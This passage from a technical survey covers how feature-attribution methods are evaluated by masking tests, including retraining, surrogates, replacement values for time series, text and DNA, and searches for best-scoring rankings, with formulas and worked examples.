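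In these two columns, every method covered by both tests scores higher on the new test than under Recursive ROAR. On the artificial stories, integrated gradients scores 98.3% on the new test and 42.0% under Recursive ROAR. Madsen and colleagues suggest that masked fine-tuning makes explanations more faithful, but admit that the comparison is imperfect. Under Recursive ROAR, each new model can learn from whatever evidence is left, which keeps accuracy up and RACU down. A fixed model can't do this, so the scores could rise even if the attributions were no better.

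The method needs a model with a mask token. Most chatbots use decoder-only models, which don't have one, but many models for DNA and proteins do, as Madsen and colleagues point out.

### Masking only part of the top

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, limit how much the test can remove. They fine-tune a copy of the explained model with up to a share $\beta$ of each input randomly masked. The attribution scores still come from the original model. To test the top $s$ positions of an input with $T$ positions, they mask a random selection of them, whose size is

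$$\min(\alpha s,\ \beta T)$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of the top positions they would otherwise mask. Take a review of 200 words with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$. Testing the top 20 words means masking 10 of them at random. Testing the top 100 means masking 20, because 50 would exceed the limit from fine-tuning. The test measures the average fall in accuracy over such random selections, and a matching version masks low-ranked positions instead.

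Zheng and colleagues tested whether the method ranks attributions correctly by making attributions with a known order. For time series and text, they replaced a growing share of integrated gradients with noise, which gave six versions from best to worst. They then computed each version's area across keep and removal fractions from 5 to 95% and correlated the resulting order with the true one.

The tests differed most clearly on a dataset of boiler faults, with 20 sensors and 36 time steps. When they masked low-ranked positions, the correlation with the true order was 0.22 for the fixed model, 0.36 for ROAR, 0.53 for random selection without fine-tuning and 0.86 for F-Fidelity. On recordings of human movement, all four tests recovered the order perfectly. On film-review sentences and yes/no questions with an LSTM, the areas from both F-Fidelity and the fixed model gave the correct order in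 the keeping test. So the evidence that sequences need the extra fine-tuning comes mainly from one small dataset.

The noise experiment is also easier than comparing two real methods. Noise makes the top-ranked positions more scattered as well as less accurate. Song and colleagues showed on images that compact masks can do far more damage than scattered ones, so a test that only rewarded compactness might recover the same order.

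Zheng and colleagues also propose using the curve to find how many positions matter. As $s$ grows, the test masks more of the decisive positions and accuracy falls further. Once the limit $\beta T$ applies, a larger $s$ only spreads the same number of masks over less important positions, and the drop in accuracy shrinks. The value of $s$ where the drop is largest can then indicate the number of decisive positions. Their proof assumes that the ranking is correct and that all the decisive positions matter equally, which real text rarely satisfies.

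### A surrogate for any set of visible positions

*Have We Learned to Explain?*, by Jethani and colleagues, introduced the separate surrogate in 2021 under the name EVAL-X. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani and colleagues give its training objective as

$$\mathcal L(\theta) = \mathbb E_{x}\,\mathbb E_{s}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(F(y\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{surr}}(y\mid m(x,s);\theta)\big)\Big]$$

Here $s$ is a random set of visible positions, $m(x,s)$ is the input with all other positions masked, and $F(y\mid x)$ is the true probability of each label given the full input. $F$ is unknown, but training an ordinary classifier on randomly masked inputs and their true labels minimises the same quantity on average. A perfectly trained surrogate would return $F(y\mid x_s)$, the best possible prediction from the visible values alone.

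The surrogate then scores every attribution by the area under the inclusion curve:

$$\text{iAUC} = \mathbb E_{n\sim U(0,100)}\,\mathbb E_{x,y}\Big[\log p_{\text{surr}}\big(y\mid m(x,\text{top}_n(e(x,y)))\big)\Big]$$

where $e(x,y)$ is the attribution and $\text{top}_n$ keeps its highest-ranked $n$%. The values are negative, and closer to zero is better. Jethani and colleagues measured 13 keep percentages, including 0, 1, 5 and 10, and joined them with the trapezoid rule. Keep fractions below 10% make up only a tenth of the area, so iAUC is not very sensitive to whether a method finds the few most decisive positions.

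The surrogate can't learn an attribution's mask code because the code never appears in its training data. In the earlier example of two random words with a coin-toss label, the surrogate's training masks are unrelated to the label, so "(mask) candle" is equally often positive and negative. The surrogate learns to give each class a probability of 50%, and it does the same when an attribution produces the mask. The same is true of the model being explained if it was trained with random masks.

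It doesn't apply to the choice of visible values. Masking based on scores for the true label can still hide evidence against that label, whichever model runs the test. Hsia and colleagues exploited a similar weakness without using the true label. They used word counts to find the words most typical of positive and negative film reviews, took a classifier's prediction for each new review, and selected the words most typical of the predicted class. The selection used nothing else about the classifier. The surrogate was right 83.7% of the time with ten words per review and 92.4% with 100 words, compared with 92.5% for the classifier on complete reviews. The selected words were valid evidence of the label for the surrogate, but the classifier might not have used any of them.

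They also trained four copies of the surrogate and used them to pick words that pointed to the predicted class. A single word per review was then enough for 84.0% accuracy. A method that tunes its scores to a surrogate can therefore do well without describing the model.

This raises the question of whether some attribution methods in *Don't be fooled* have an advantage because they also compute their scores with a surrogate. One of them, SHAP-S, is ordinary SHAP with a surrogate in place of the original model. It scored −0.095 on heart recordings and −0.614 on hospital notes, compared with −0.097 and −0.615 for SHAP, and did slightly worse than SHAP on retinas. Using a surrogate therefore gave little advantage by itself.

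Training one surrogate is much faster than retraining repeatedly. For the hospital notes, it took 39 minutes. Retraining for eight attribution methods at the 11 percentages between 0 and 100 would require 88 trainings, or about 57 hours at the same speed. It would also require attributions for the training set, which is eight times as large as the test set. SHAP took 1,343 minutes on the test notes, so it would take more than a week on the training notes.

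### Random masks are not attribution masks

Random masks can differ from an attribution's masks in both size and shape, so Turbé and colleagues make too strong a claim when they conclude that distribution shift cannot explain the drop in the output of a model trained on random masks.

EVAL-X keeps each position visible with a probability of one half. In a text of 100 tokens, about 50 are then visible, and the chance of ten or fewer is below one in $10^{16}$. The surrogate will never have trained on such a text, but a test at a keep fraction of 10% uses only such texts. Masked fine-tuning fixes this by drawing the masking rate first, so that about a tenth of the masked texts have 10% or less of their tokens visible.

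The shape of the masks is harder to fix. Ten positions masked at random out of 100 have about a one in 190 billion chance of forming one unbroken run, but an attribution that marks a phrase or a heartbeat will often produce such runs. Overwriting blocks of up to seven steps during training helps, but a single run of 25 steps in a series of 500 is still unusual, because masking that many steps would take at least four blocks, which would rarely touch.

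The general surrogate may still predict well on unfamiliar mask shapes. To check this, one can train a second surrogate only on random masks with the same size and typical run length as the attribution's masks. If the second surrogate predicts the label much better than the general one on inputs masked by the attribution, the general surrogate was not good enough for the test. Mask leakage can't explain the difference, because the second surrogate's training masks are also independent of the label.

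### Which model does the result describe?

The earlier film-review classifier uses only the rating, but a word such as "superb" could reveal the label just as well. The surrogate often trains on reviews with the rating masked, so it would learn to use both. It would then reach 100% accuracy from "superb" alone, and an attribution that wrongly credits "superb" would get a perfect score.

A researcher can instead train the surrogate to reproduce the classifier's predictions, which is closer to the purpose of an attribution. This changes nothing in this example, because the surrogate can infer from "superb" that the rating is probably high, and therefore what the classifier would predict.

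Training the explained model with random masks avoids this mismatch but may change the model. A classifier that often has to work without the rating will learn to use "superb" too. The test may then describe the new classifier correctly when an engineer wants to know whether the old one relied on the rating. Equal accuracy doesn't show that the model is unchanged, because two classifiers can be equally accurate and use different evidence. In *Don't be fooled*, the surrogates scored almost the same as the original models on complete inputs (0.774 against 0.775 for hospital notes, where 1 is perfect), but they may still have used different words.

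The problem disappears if people use the mask-trained model itself. Madsen and colleagues intend this, and they acknowledge that a developer has to plan for it before training. For a classifier already in use, random-mask training is possible only with a surrogate or a fine-tuned copy, and its results need to be compared with the fixed model.

The table compares the options for six attribution methods and a random ranking, tested at nine fractions with five seeds.

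| Test | What it measures | Extra trainings | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | How the explained model responds to masked inputs | 0 | Distribution shift |
| Full retraining (ROAR or KAR) | How well new models can predict the label from the masked inputs | 315 for either test | Mask leakage, and evidence that the explained model ignored |
| Explained model trained with random masks | How that model responds to masked inputs | 0, but training takes longer | Training may change what the model uses, and attribution masks may look unfamiliar |
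| Separate surrogate | How well the visible positions predict the label | 5 | Credit for evidence that the explained model ignored, and poor predictions on unfamiliar masks |

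## What goes wrong when the masked positions belong to a sequence?

A model trained without masks treats the values that replace masked positions as real data. In a sequence, these values may also be inconsistent with the neighbouring positions, or the neighbours may reveal what was masked.

### Filling a gap in a heart-rate record

Suppose a patient's hourly heart rate reads 82, 84, 83, 118, 121, 119, 90, 86, and a model raises an alarm because of the three high readings. The table shows how different replacements would change the record if we masked hour 5 alone or hours 4 to 6 together (the numbers are invented).

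| Replacement | Hour 5 masked | Hours 4 to 6 masked | Largest hourly change, hours 4 to 6 masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 121 | 118, 121, 119 | 35 |
| Zero | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 90 |
| Patient's own mean | 98 | 98, 98, 98 | 15 |
| Last visible value carried forward | 118 | 83, 83, 83 | 7 |
| Random draws from other patients | 94 | 71, 94, 80 | 23 |
| Draws that fit the visible readings | 120 | 85, 88, 87 | 4 |

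Masking hour 5 alone hides very little, because the readings of 118 and 119 on either side still show the fast heart rate. Carrying the last value forward or sampling a value that fits the neighboring readings nearly restores the masked one. An attribution that correctly ranks hour 5 first may therefore look useless at the first step of a deletion test.

Replacing a heart rate with zero implies that the heart has stopped, so a model that reacts to sudden changes could predict a higher risk after the masking. For a drug's infusion rate, zero is an ordinary value. If the researcher has standardised the data, zero is the training mean. A constant replacement value can also resemble one class more than another, which may contribute to the class-dependent effects that *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) investigates.

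The patient's own mean is also a flawed replacement, because it includes the readings that the test is supposed to hide. The mean is 98, whereas the other five readings average 85. If the heart rate had stayed at 120 throughout, replacing any reading with the mean would change nothing, even if the prediction depended on that level.

Recent tests use several of these options. *NVExplain* (2026), which explains forecasts, replaces each of the most important past readings with its channel's mean over the dataset. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) describes each stretch of a series by a list of shares that add up to 1, and replaces the top-ranked lists with zeros, equal shares or the training average. No real stretch could produce a list of zeros, because its shares would not add up to 1.

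Hospital records add another difficulty because measurements arrive at irregular times. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, mask a measurement by deleting it or by replacing it with either the training median or the same patient's nearest observed value. They prefer the nearest value because it gives the most realistic record. In the heart-rate example, though, it would only change 121 to 118 or 119. Only deletion hides that someone took the measurement, which can matter when doctors order a test because they are worried.

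### The replacement value changes the correct ranking

In a linear model with weights $w_i$, replacing the input $x_i$ with $r_i$ lowers the output by

$$w_i\,(x_i - r_i)$$

For example, a linear model might have two input readings with weights 2 and 0.5 and values 0.1 and 3. Replacing each reading with zero lowers the output by 0.2 and 1.5 respectively, so the second reading matters more. If their training means are −1.4 and 2.8, replacing each reading with its mean lowers the output by 3.0 and 0.1, so the first matters more. Each ranking is correct for its own replacement values. Integrated gradients gives exactly these numbers when its baseline is the replacement value $r$, so it has an advantage in any test that replaces inputs with its baseline.

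Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, show for images that the best attribution method in a deletion test depends on what replaces the deleted inputs. They prove that when the replacement is zero, input times gradient and integrated gradients give some of the best possible rankings of a linear model's inputs. When the test adds random noise instead, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are best. They also ran deletion tests on more than 15 attribution methods with a standard image network, and the order of the methods depended heavily on the replacement.

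The replacement was meant to remove information while keeping the picture close to real data. Removal was measured by how far the network's class scores shrank, and closeness by comparing the network's internal features with those of the nearest real picture. Existing replacements that removed more information also moved the pictures further from real data. Insertion ranked the methods more consistently than deletion, but 80% of its score came from pictures far from the training data, so the consistency is not evidence of a better test.

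Filling the gap from its context doesn't avoid the trade-off, because the filling can restore the masked evidence, as when a language model puts "superb" back. In an example from Picard and colleagues, a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them, and a generative model replaces the masked snow with more snow.

Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, extended the comparison to audio and EEG (recordings of the brain's electrical activity). They replaced masked values with zeros, interpolated values or, in a new approach, values from an adversarial version of the input, which has small changes chosen to make the model fail. They ranked attribution methods in six settings, such as the time steps of an EEG, and the top method was never the same for all three replacements. For EEG time steps, integrated gradients ranked first with zeros, the magnitude of input times gradient with interpolation,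 and SmoothGrad-Squared with adversarial values.

Hsieh and colleagues argue for the adversarial values partly because a random ranking scored closer to zero with them on the area between the two masking orders. This is weak evidence, because a random ranking scores zero on average with any replacement. A value further from zero may only reflect noise, which their formula magnifies when full masking barely lowers accuracy. They also found that the two masking orders agreed with each other best under adversarial values in 30 of 48 configurations. But adversarial values push the model towards an error instead of hiding information, so the test may partly measure which positions are most vulnerable to adversarial changes.

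### Dynamask and WinIT on intensive-care records

Crabbé and van der Schaar built the dependence between neighbouring readings into their attribution method, Dynamask. It learns a number $m_{t,i}$ between 0 and 1 for each measurement $i$ at each time $t$. One version blends every reading with the average $\mu_{t,i}$ of the readings around it:

$$\tilde x_{t,i} = m_{t,i}\,x_{t,i} + (1-m_{t,i})\,\mu_{t,i}$$

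A mask value of 1 leaves the reading intact. The method searches for the mask that changes the model's output least while keeping only a chosen fraction of the readings, and those readings count as important.

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested Dynamask on MIMIC-III, a public collection of intensive-care records. A recurrent network used 48 hours of 31 measurements to predict whether a patient would die. They replaced the top-ranked readings with the patient's own mean for that measurement. Replacing the readings Dynamask chose changed the output more than replacing those chosen by any other method, yet most predictions stayed in the same class. They infer that the replacement rarely makes a record look like one from the opposite class, perhaps because a measurement that was abnormal for two days also has an abnormal mean. The test may also favour Dynamask, because both replace readings with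 averages over time.

Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2023), in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, point out that masking one reading cannot remove its information if later readings repeat it. They compared three ways of masking more of the series, and each fills the gap by carrying forward the last value before it:

- **END** masks the marked reading and every later reading of the same measurement. It comes from earlier work by Tonekaboni and colleagues.
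- **STD** stops once the measurement has moved more than one standard deviation away from the marked reading.
- **STD-BAL** applies STD down the ranking until it has masked a fixed number of readings.

Suppose the standard deviation in the heart-rate record is 15 and the attribution marks hour 4. STD replaces hours 4 to 6 with 83 and stops at the reading of 90, while END also replaces hours 7 and 8. If the attribution marks the peak at hour 5, both STD and END carry forward 118, so the evidence for the alarm remains. These tests therefore favour methods that mark the start of a change over methods that mark its peak.

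END also favours methods that mark early hours, because an early mark masks more of the record. In a 48-hour record, marking hour 5 masks 44 readings, while marking hour 45 masks four. Integrated gradients tended to mark late hours, which Leung and colleagues attribute to gradients shrinking as they propagate back through a recurrent network.

Their own method, WinIT, scores the reading at time $a$ by comparing the effects of two gaps in the data. It measures how much the prediction at time $b$ changes when the measurement is unknown from $a$ to $b$, then subtracts the change when it is unknown from $a+1$ to $b$. The difference is large if the prediction changed because of something that happened at time $a$. A generative model fills the gaps with plausible values based on the earlier readings.

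Leung and colleagues tested the methods on the MIMIC-III mortality task by masking each patient's top 50 readings with END. The area under the ROC curve, 0.81 on complete records, fell by 0.099 with WinIT's ranking, 0.082 with Dynamask's and 0.020 with that of integrated gradients. WinIT also led with STD and STD-BAL, but the relative performance of the gradient methods and the older removal-based methods changed, so part of the gradient methods' poor result came from the way END masks. The three strategies are not fully independent tests of WinIT, because they all favor methods that find the start of a change, which WinIT is designed to do.

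### Evidence that cancels

Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, retested many of these methods on MIMIC-III mortality and found nearly the reverse ranking. They criticize the usual tests for masking evidence for and against the prediction together and measuring only the net change.

Suppose a model predicts a 0.60 probability that a patient will die. Four readings contribute +0.20, −0.18, +0.03 and +0.02, and masking a reading removes its contribution. A correct ranking by magnitude masks the two largest contributions first, so the probability falls to 0.40 and then rises to 0.58, a net change of only 0.02. A poor ranking that starts with the two smallest contributions lowers the probability to 0.57 and then 0.55, a net change of 0.05, so it scores better than the correct ranking.

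Jang and colleagues propose adding up the size of every step instead. Write $F(x)$ for the list of class probabilities and $x_k^{\uparrow}$ for the input without its $k$ highest-ranked readings. The cumulative prediction difference is

$$\mathrm{CPD} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\big\|F(x_k^{\uparrow}) - F(x_{k+1}^{\uparrow})\big\|_1$$

The double bars denote the sum of the absolute changes over all classes, so with two classes each change counts twice. In the example, the correct ranking scores 2 × (0.20 + 0.18) = 0.76 and the poor one 2 × (0.03 + 0.02) = 0.10. Cumulative prediction preservation (CPP) uses the same sum but masks the *lowest*-ranked readings first, so a smaller value is better. On CPP, the correct ranking scores 0.10 and the poor one 0.76.

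The table compares comprehensiveness, measured after masking 20% of the readings at once, with CPD over the first 50 readings. Both tests replaced the masked readings with zero. Extrmask and ContraLSP learn masks, as Dynamask does.

| Method | Comprehensiveness (percentage points) | CPD |
|---|---|---|
| Extrmask | 23.4 | 0.204 |
| ContraLSP | 12.7 | 0.013 |
| Dynamask | 1.6 | 0.052 |
| GradSHAP | 0.6 | 0.327 |
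| TIMING | 0.4 | 0.366 |
| WinIT | 0.3 | 0.020 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.1 | 0.342 |

Integrated gradients rises from last place to second, and ContraLSP falls from second place to last. A further experiment by Jang and colleagues supports the explanation that evidence cancels. When they masked the top 10% by the magnitude of integrated gradients, 97.4% of predictions stayed the same. When they ranked the same scores with their signs, only 85.5% stayed the same, a larger effect than any of the recent methods achieved in that comparison. A signed ranking therefore avoids much of the cancellation without a new metric.

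CPD's weakness is that it counts every change in the output, whatever the cause. An output that alternates between 0.6 and 0.5 for 50 steps scores 10, even though it ends where it began. Unnatural inputs could cause such changes. Jang and colleagues warn that a ranking that deliberately alternates positive and negative readings can inflate the score. A random ranking would show how much change comes from masking in any order, but their main comparison doesn't include one.

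The replacement value also affects the result. TIMING is a version of integrated gradients that scales some readings down to zero, leaves others intact, and averages over many random choices of segments. With zeros as the replacement, it beats ordinary integrated gradients by 0.366 to 0.342. With averages, the scores are 0.177 and 0.172, a gap smaller than the standard errors of 0.011. On the boiler-fault data, however, TIMING leads clearly with both replacements (1.58 against 0.75 with zeros, 1.26 against 0.76 with averages). On two other datasets the replacement made no difference, probably because their series already had a mean of zero.

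A high CPD doesn't guarantee that a method finds the evidence that determined the label. On an artificial dataset with planted evidence, ContraLSP recovered far more of it than TIMING (0.85 against 0.43 on a recall measure) but had a lower CPD (0.158 against 0.208). Jang and colleagues reply that a model need not use the evidence that the researcher planted. That is true, but it doesn't show which method described this model better.

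Hsieh and colleagues saw a related problem with the signs of attribution scores for sound waves and EEG recordings. Masking the positions with the lowest signed scores first sometimes lowered accuracy sharply, perhaps because those positions held strong negative evidence. Using absolute values avoids this but can distort a frequency analysis of the scores. If the scores oscillate evenly around zero ten times per second, their absolute values oscillate twenty times per second.

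### Negation, grammar and length in text

Masking "denies" in the earlier hospital note leaves "(mask) chest pain", which a model may treat as a report of chest pain. The large change in output correctly shows that "denies" was necessary, but the masked note now contains evidence for the opposite conclusion, not just less evidence than the original. Masking the whole phrase removes the statement without reversing it.

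The same happens with weaker qualifiers. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, by Huang and Chan, discusses a film review containing the phrase "very little positive". An insertion test that restores "positive" first would briefly turn the negative review into a favourable one, even though the word belongs to the decisive phrase.

Masks can also break the grammar without removing relevant evidence. If a test masks "is" in "the acting is superb", the opinion remains clear to a person, but a model trained on fluent text may change its prediction because the grammar is broken. A random ranking is a fairer comparison if it masks kinds of words similar to those the attribution ranking masks, because losing a verb may disrupt a sentence more than losing an adjective.

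Replacing each word with one mask token leaves the length of the text visible. If long reviews tend to be negative, accuracy can stay above chance even when every word is masked. Deleting the words only partly solves this. If a test deletes half of every review, a 200-word review shrinks to 100 words and a 20-word review to 10, so a model can still use the difference in length.

### Language models without a mask token

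Decoder-only language models, which generate text one token at a time, often have no mask token, and setting many word embeddings to zero creates very unnatural inputs. Zhao and Shan therefore proposed a softer test in 2024 that uses the attribution scores as probabilities. If a word has a score $s_i$ between 0 and 1, the test keeps its embedding with probability $s_i$ and otherwise sets it to zero.

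The test then measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token move. Let $\Delta_{\text{keep}}$ be the change when high-scoring words tend to stay, $\Delta_{\text{remove}}$ the change when they tend to go, and $\Delta_0$ the change when every embedding is zero. The two scores are

$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_0 - \Delta_{\text{keep}})}{\Delta_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{remove}}}{\Delta_0}$$

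Soft-NS measures sufficiency and Soft-NC measures comprehensiveness. Higher is better for both.

Huang and Chan noticed that this comparison is unfair because a method with a higher average score keeps more words, and the output stays closer to the original regardless of which words they are. On long film reviews, random scores kept about 80 words on average and integrated gradients kept 18. Random scores reached a Soft-NS of 0.132, while the best of the six established methods reached 0.089.

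Their remedy raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

A four-word text with scores of 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01 has an average score of 0.25, so the original test keeps one word on average. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the scores become 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, which average 0.4. This allows a fair comparison with any other method whose scores for the text also average 0.4. The words keep the same ranking, but the gaps between their scores still affect the result, unlike in an ordinary deletion test.

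Huang and Chan used 19 targets from 5% to 95%, averaged 15 random draws at each, and took the area under the curve. They compared eight attribution methods and random scores on the open models Llama 3.1 and Mistral, using three classification and two text-generation datasets. On sufficiency, all eight methods beat random scores on average for both models, though no method was clearly best. Comprehensiveness separated them less well. On short film-review sentences, random scores came first for one model and second for the other.

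Huang and Chan's method, Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention, had the highest average comprehensiveness for both models. For one of them, its average of 0.919 depends heavily on a single dataset of yes/no questions, where it scored 2.398. Without that dataset, it would rank fourth. A score above 1 means zeroing some of the words changed the output more than zeroing all of them, which suggests the partly zeroed texts were themselves disruptive. Equalising the number of words cannot correct this, and they acknowledge that zeroed embeddings may still differ from natural text.

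They also offer a version that freezes the model's attention weights at their values for the complete text. In the ordinary version, the model redistributes its attention when words disappear, so the result combines the effect of losing a word's content with the effect of the changed attention. Freezing the weights isolates the first effect, but it tests the model with attention weights that it would never produce on the masked text.

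### Replacing letters in DNA and proteins

Setting all four numbers that encode a DNA letter to zero gives an input that corresponds to no real letter. Random letters keep the input valid but can accidentally create evidence, such as a binding site. A particular six-letter site appears in about 5% of random 200-letter sequences, and in more if the protein tolerates a mismatch. Averaging over many random replacements reduces the effect of these accidents.

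Shuffling the masked letters among themselves preserves the proportions of A, C, G and T, so it is useful for testing whether a model relies on a particular motif. It works poorly if the model relies on those proportions. The choice between random and shuffled letters also arises for proteins, which have twenty letters, and a randomly drawn amino acid may be one that rarely occurs in that part of a real protein. Running the test both ways would show whether the ranking of methods depends on this choice.

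### Value or position?

A reading can matter because of its value or because of when it occurs, and masking removes both. Suppose a model adds 3 points to a patient's risk score if a fever follows an operation, and nothing otherwise. In a record where the fever comes first, masking either event changes nothing, so both appear unimportant in a deletion test. Masking either one would lower the score by 3 points if the order were reversed.

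Hill, Hill and colleagues (2025), in *OrdShap*, separate the two effects by computing Shapley values for reordered sequences. Write $\gamma_{i,\ell}$ for the average contribution of event $i$ when it stands at position $\ell$ and the other events take every possible order. With $n$ positions, the value importance is the average over positions:

$$\bar\gamma_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\ell=1}^{n}\gamma_{i,\ell}$$

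The position importance is the slope of the line that best fits $\gamma_{i,\ell}$ as a function of $\ell$. In the example, the fever contributes 0 in first place and 1.5 in second place, where it shares the 3 points equally with the operation. Its value importance is 0.75 and its position importance is 1.5. The operation has the same value importance, but its position importance is −1.5 because it contributes only when it comes first.

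In one of their hospital cases, a model predicted that a patient would stay less than three days, and KernelSHAP, an ordinary Shapley-based method, gave a high score to a routine bedside glucose test. OrdShap attributed most of that importance to the test's position. The same test later in the record shifted the prediction towards a longer stay. Someone who saw only the KernelSHAP score might have concluded that the test itself was informative.

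Hill and colleagues tested the position scores without masking anything, by moving events towards the start or the end of the record, as the scores indicated. On two collections of intensive-care records, this generally raised the probability of the predicted class. On film reviews, moving whole sentences hardly changed the output, so that sentiment model relied little on sentence order.

OrdShap's value scores were tested by keeping or removing positions and also shuffling the remaining ones. OrdShap came first in nine of ten comparisons, though often by a small margin. On one mortality task, for example, its area in the removal test was 0.472, against 0.481 for integrated gradients and 0.694 for random scores (lower is better). The shuffling gives OrdShap an advantage, because its value scores are averages over shuffled sequences, while the other methods explain predictions for sequences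 in their original order.

Reordering events is a useful control for a masking test, although it also shifts the input distribution. For example, it can place a treatment before the diagnosis that led to it. If moving the top-ranked events changes the output about as much as masking them does, the model may be responding to their timing more than to their values. This control is especially relevant when a test deletes events, because deletion also changes the positions of the events that remain.

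## Does a high score mean that the attribution is right?

Researchers can check a masking test by building data in which they know where the evidence is, then seeing whether attributions that identify it get high scores. They can also search for the ranking with the highest possible score and see whether it is a believable explanation.

### Scores that depend on the class

Baer and colleagues ran deletion tests in both masking orders on four public time series datasets, with two networks and five attribution methods. They masked 2% of the steps at a time, up to half of each series, and computed the degradation score, which is the area between the curves for the two orders.

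On recordings from a car component, feature occlusion scored 0.205 with the InceptionTime network when time steps were replaced with zero. Subtracting half the difference between the two class scores lowered this to −0.001. Because both classes were sampled equally, the corrected score is the lower of the two class scores. Feature occlusion therefore scored about 0.41 on one class and about zero on the other. The same correction lowered the score for integrated gradients from 0.173 to 0.000.

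Baer and colleagues suspect that networks associate the replacement value with one of the classes, much as Han and Kim's CTCF model classified a fully masked DNA sequence as "binds". If a network has such a default class, masking can't change its predictions of that class, however good the ranking is. Consistent with this, the replacement value strongly affected the scores. When Baer and colleagues tried constants between −2 and 2, the negative ones generally gave negative corrected scores.

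But a score near zero on one class can have other causes. The attributions may be worse for that class, or the class may be identified by the absence of something, which no single time step can show. We can't tell these explanations apart on real recordings, because nobody knows the correct attribution.

### Planted waves and pulses

The same group therefore used artificial data in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* Each series had 150 steps of random noise, with one feature added at a random place: a constant shift, a bell-shaped pulse, a wave or a rising trend. In four datasets the feature was twice as strong in class 1 as in class 0, and in the other four it was twice as long (60 steps instead of 30). They trained two networks on each dataset, and all but one of the 16 exceeded 89% accuracy.

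To compare attributions with the planted feature, they used precision and recall. Precision is the share of highlighted steps that lie inside the planted window, and recall is the share of the window that is highlighted. Highlighting more and more steps, in order of score, traces a curve of precision against recall with area $A$. Random scores reach an area of about $p$, the share of the series that the window covers, so the normalised score is

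$$A' = \frac{A - p}{1 - p}$$

A perfect attribution scores 1 and a random one scores 0. The masking test masked as many steps as the window contained and computed the degradation score.

The two measures often gave different results for which class had the better attributions. Averaged over networks and methods, class 1 scored better on seven of the eight datasets in the comparison with the planted window, while class 0 scored better on six in the masking test. For individual series, the rank correlation between the two scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.29. The table shows one of the largest reversals, for the network ResNet on waves of different strength, with zeros as the replacement value. Each number is the mean of three attribution methods.

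| Measure | Class 0 (weak wave) | Class 1 (strong wave) |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the planted window ($A'$) | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| Degradation score | 0.62 | 0.07 |

The detailed results show that most of the reversal comes from ResNet. With ResNet, class 0 had the higher degradation score on all six datasets that used pulses, waves or trends. With InceptionTime, class 1 scored higher on four of those six, which agrees with the planted window. One of the other two was nearly a tie, and the other was the dataset that InceptionTime classified with only 72% accuracy.

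Baer and colleagues argue that the high accuracy of their networks rules out a bias towards one class. But accuracy on complete series doesn't show which class a network predicts when the series is masked. Two equally accurate networks can favour different classes on masked input, which would explain why their networks gave opposite results on the same data. The networks' output for fully masked series would help to settle this.

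### Is the planted answer the right one?

A planted feature shows where the evidence is in the data. The network may use only part of it, or something else as well.

In the datasets with features of different length, both classes contain the same wave, and a short wave is identifiable as short because plain noise resumes after 30 steps. Those later steps lie outside the planted window, so an attribution that correctly marks them loses precision. To detect a constant shift, a network may need only the moment when the level changes. Baer and colleagues acknowledge that a correct attribution of such a network would miss most of the window and score poorly.

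Showing that the network uses the planted feature therefore requires evidence that doesn't come from attributions. Shah and colleagues got such evidence for their pictures of digits when they blanked the meaningless half of each picture and found that almost no predictions changed.

In text, a researcher can plant a shortcut, a word that gives away the label, and test whether attributions reveal it. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) offers a protocol for this test and compares many configurations of the four most popular attribution methods for text classifiers. Some configurations that earlier work had dismissed as inferior revealed the shortcuts more reliably than the recommended ones.

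To confirm that a classifier has learned the shortcut, a researcher can insert the word into new reviews and count how often the prediction changes. Even if it nearly always changes, the classifier may also use "superb", so an attribution that ranks "superb" second isn't necessarily wrong. Planted words can show whether a method ranks a known cause near the top, but not whether the rest of its ranking is right. They are also easy cases, because a planted word can change the prediction by itself, unlike the words in "not bad", which have their effect only in combination.

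### Searching for the highest score

The other approach is to search for the best-scoring ranking. If insertion and deletion use the same replacement value, the difference between their areas for an input with $n$ positions is, apart from the end points,

$$\max_{\tau}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\Big[f\big(x_{\text{top }k}\big) - f\big(x_{\text{without top }k}\big)\Big]$$

where $\tau$ is the ranking, $x_{\text{top }k}$ shows only its first $k$ positions, and $x_{\text{without top }k}$ masks them. Wang and Wang (2024), in *Benchmarking Deletion Metrics with the Principled Explanations*, prove that even the deletion half of the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly.

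Two methods approximate the best ranking. The greedy method masks whichever position lowers the output most at each step, and it finds the best ranking if the contributions of the positions add up. The slower method, simulated annealing, repeatedly swaps two positions in the ranking. It keeps swaps that improve the score and occasionally accepts one that worsens it, so that it doesn't get stuck at a ranking that no single swap can improve.

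The best-scoring ranking can differ from a fair attribution even when the masks cause no distribution shift. Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.1 probability of being positive, adds 0.6 if it sees "great" or "liked" (or both), and adds 0.2 if it sees "funny". The Shapley values are 0.3 for "great", 0.3 for "liked" and 0.2 for "funny". With the trapezoid rule, the possible rankings score as follows ("great" and "liked" are interchangeable):

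| Ranking | Insertion area | Deletion area | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| great, liked, funny | 0.633 | 0.567 | 0.067 |
| great, funny, liked | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0 |
| funny, great, liked | 0.567 | 0.633 | −0.067 |

Insertion is best when "funny" is ranked second, because "liked" adds nothing once "great" is visible. Deletion is best when "funny" is ranked last, because the probability falls by 0.6 only when both other words are gone. The difference between the areas restores the Shapley order in this example, but it may not for other models.

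### Search on text classifiers

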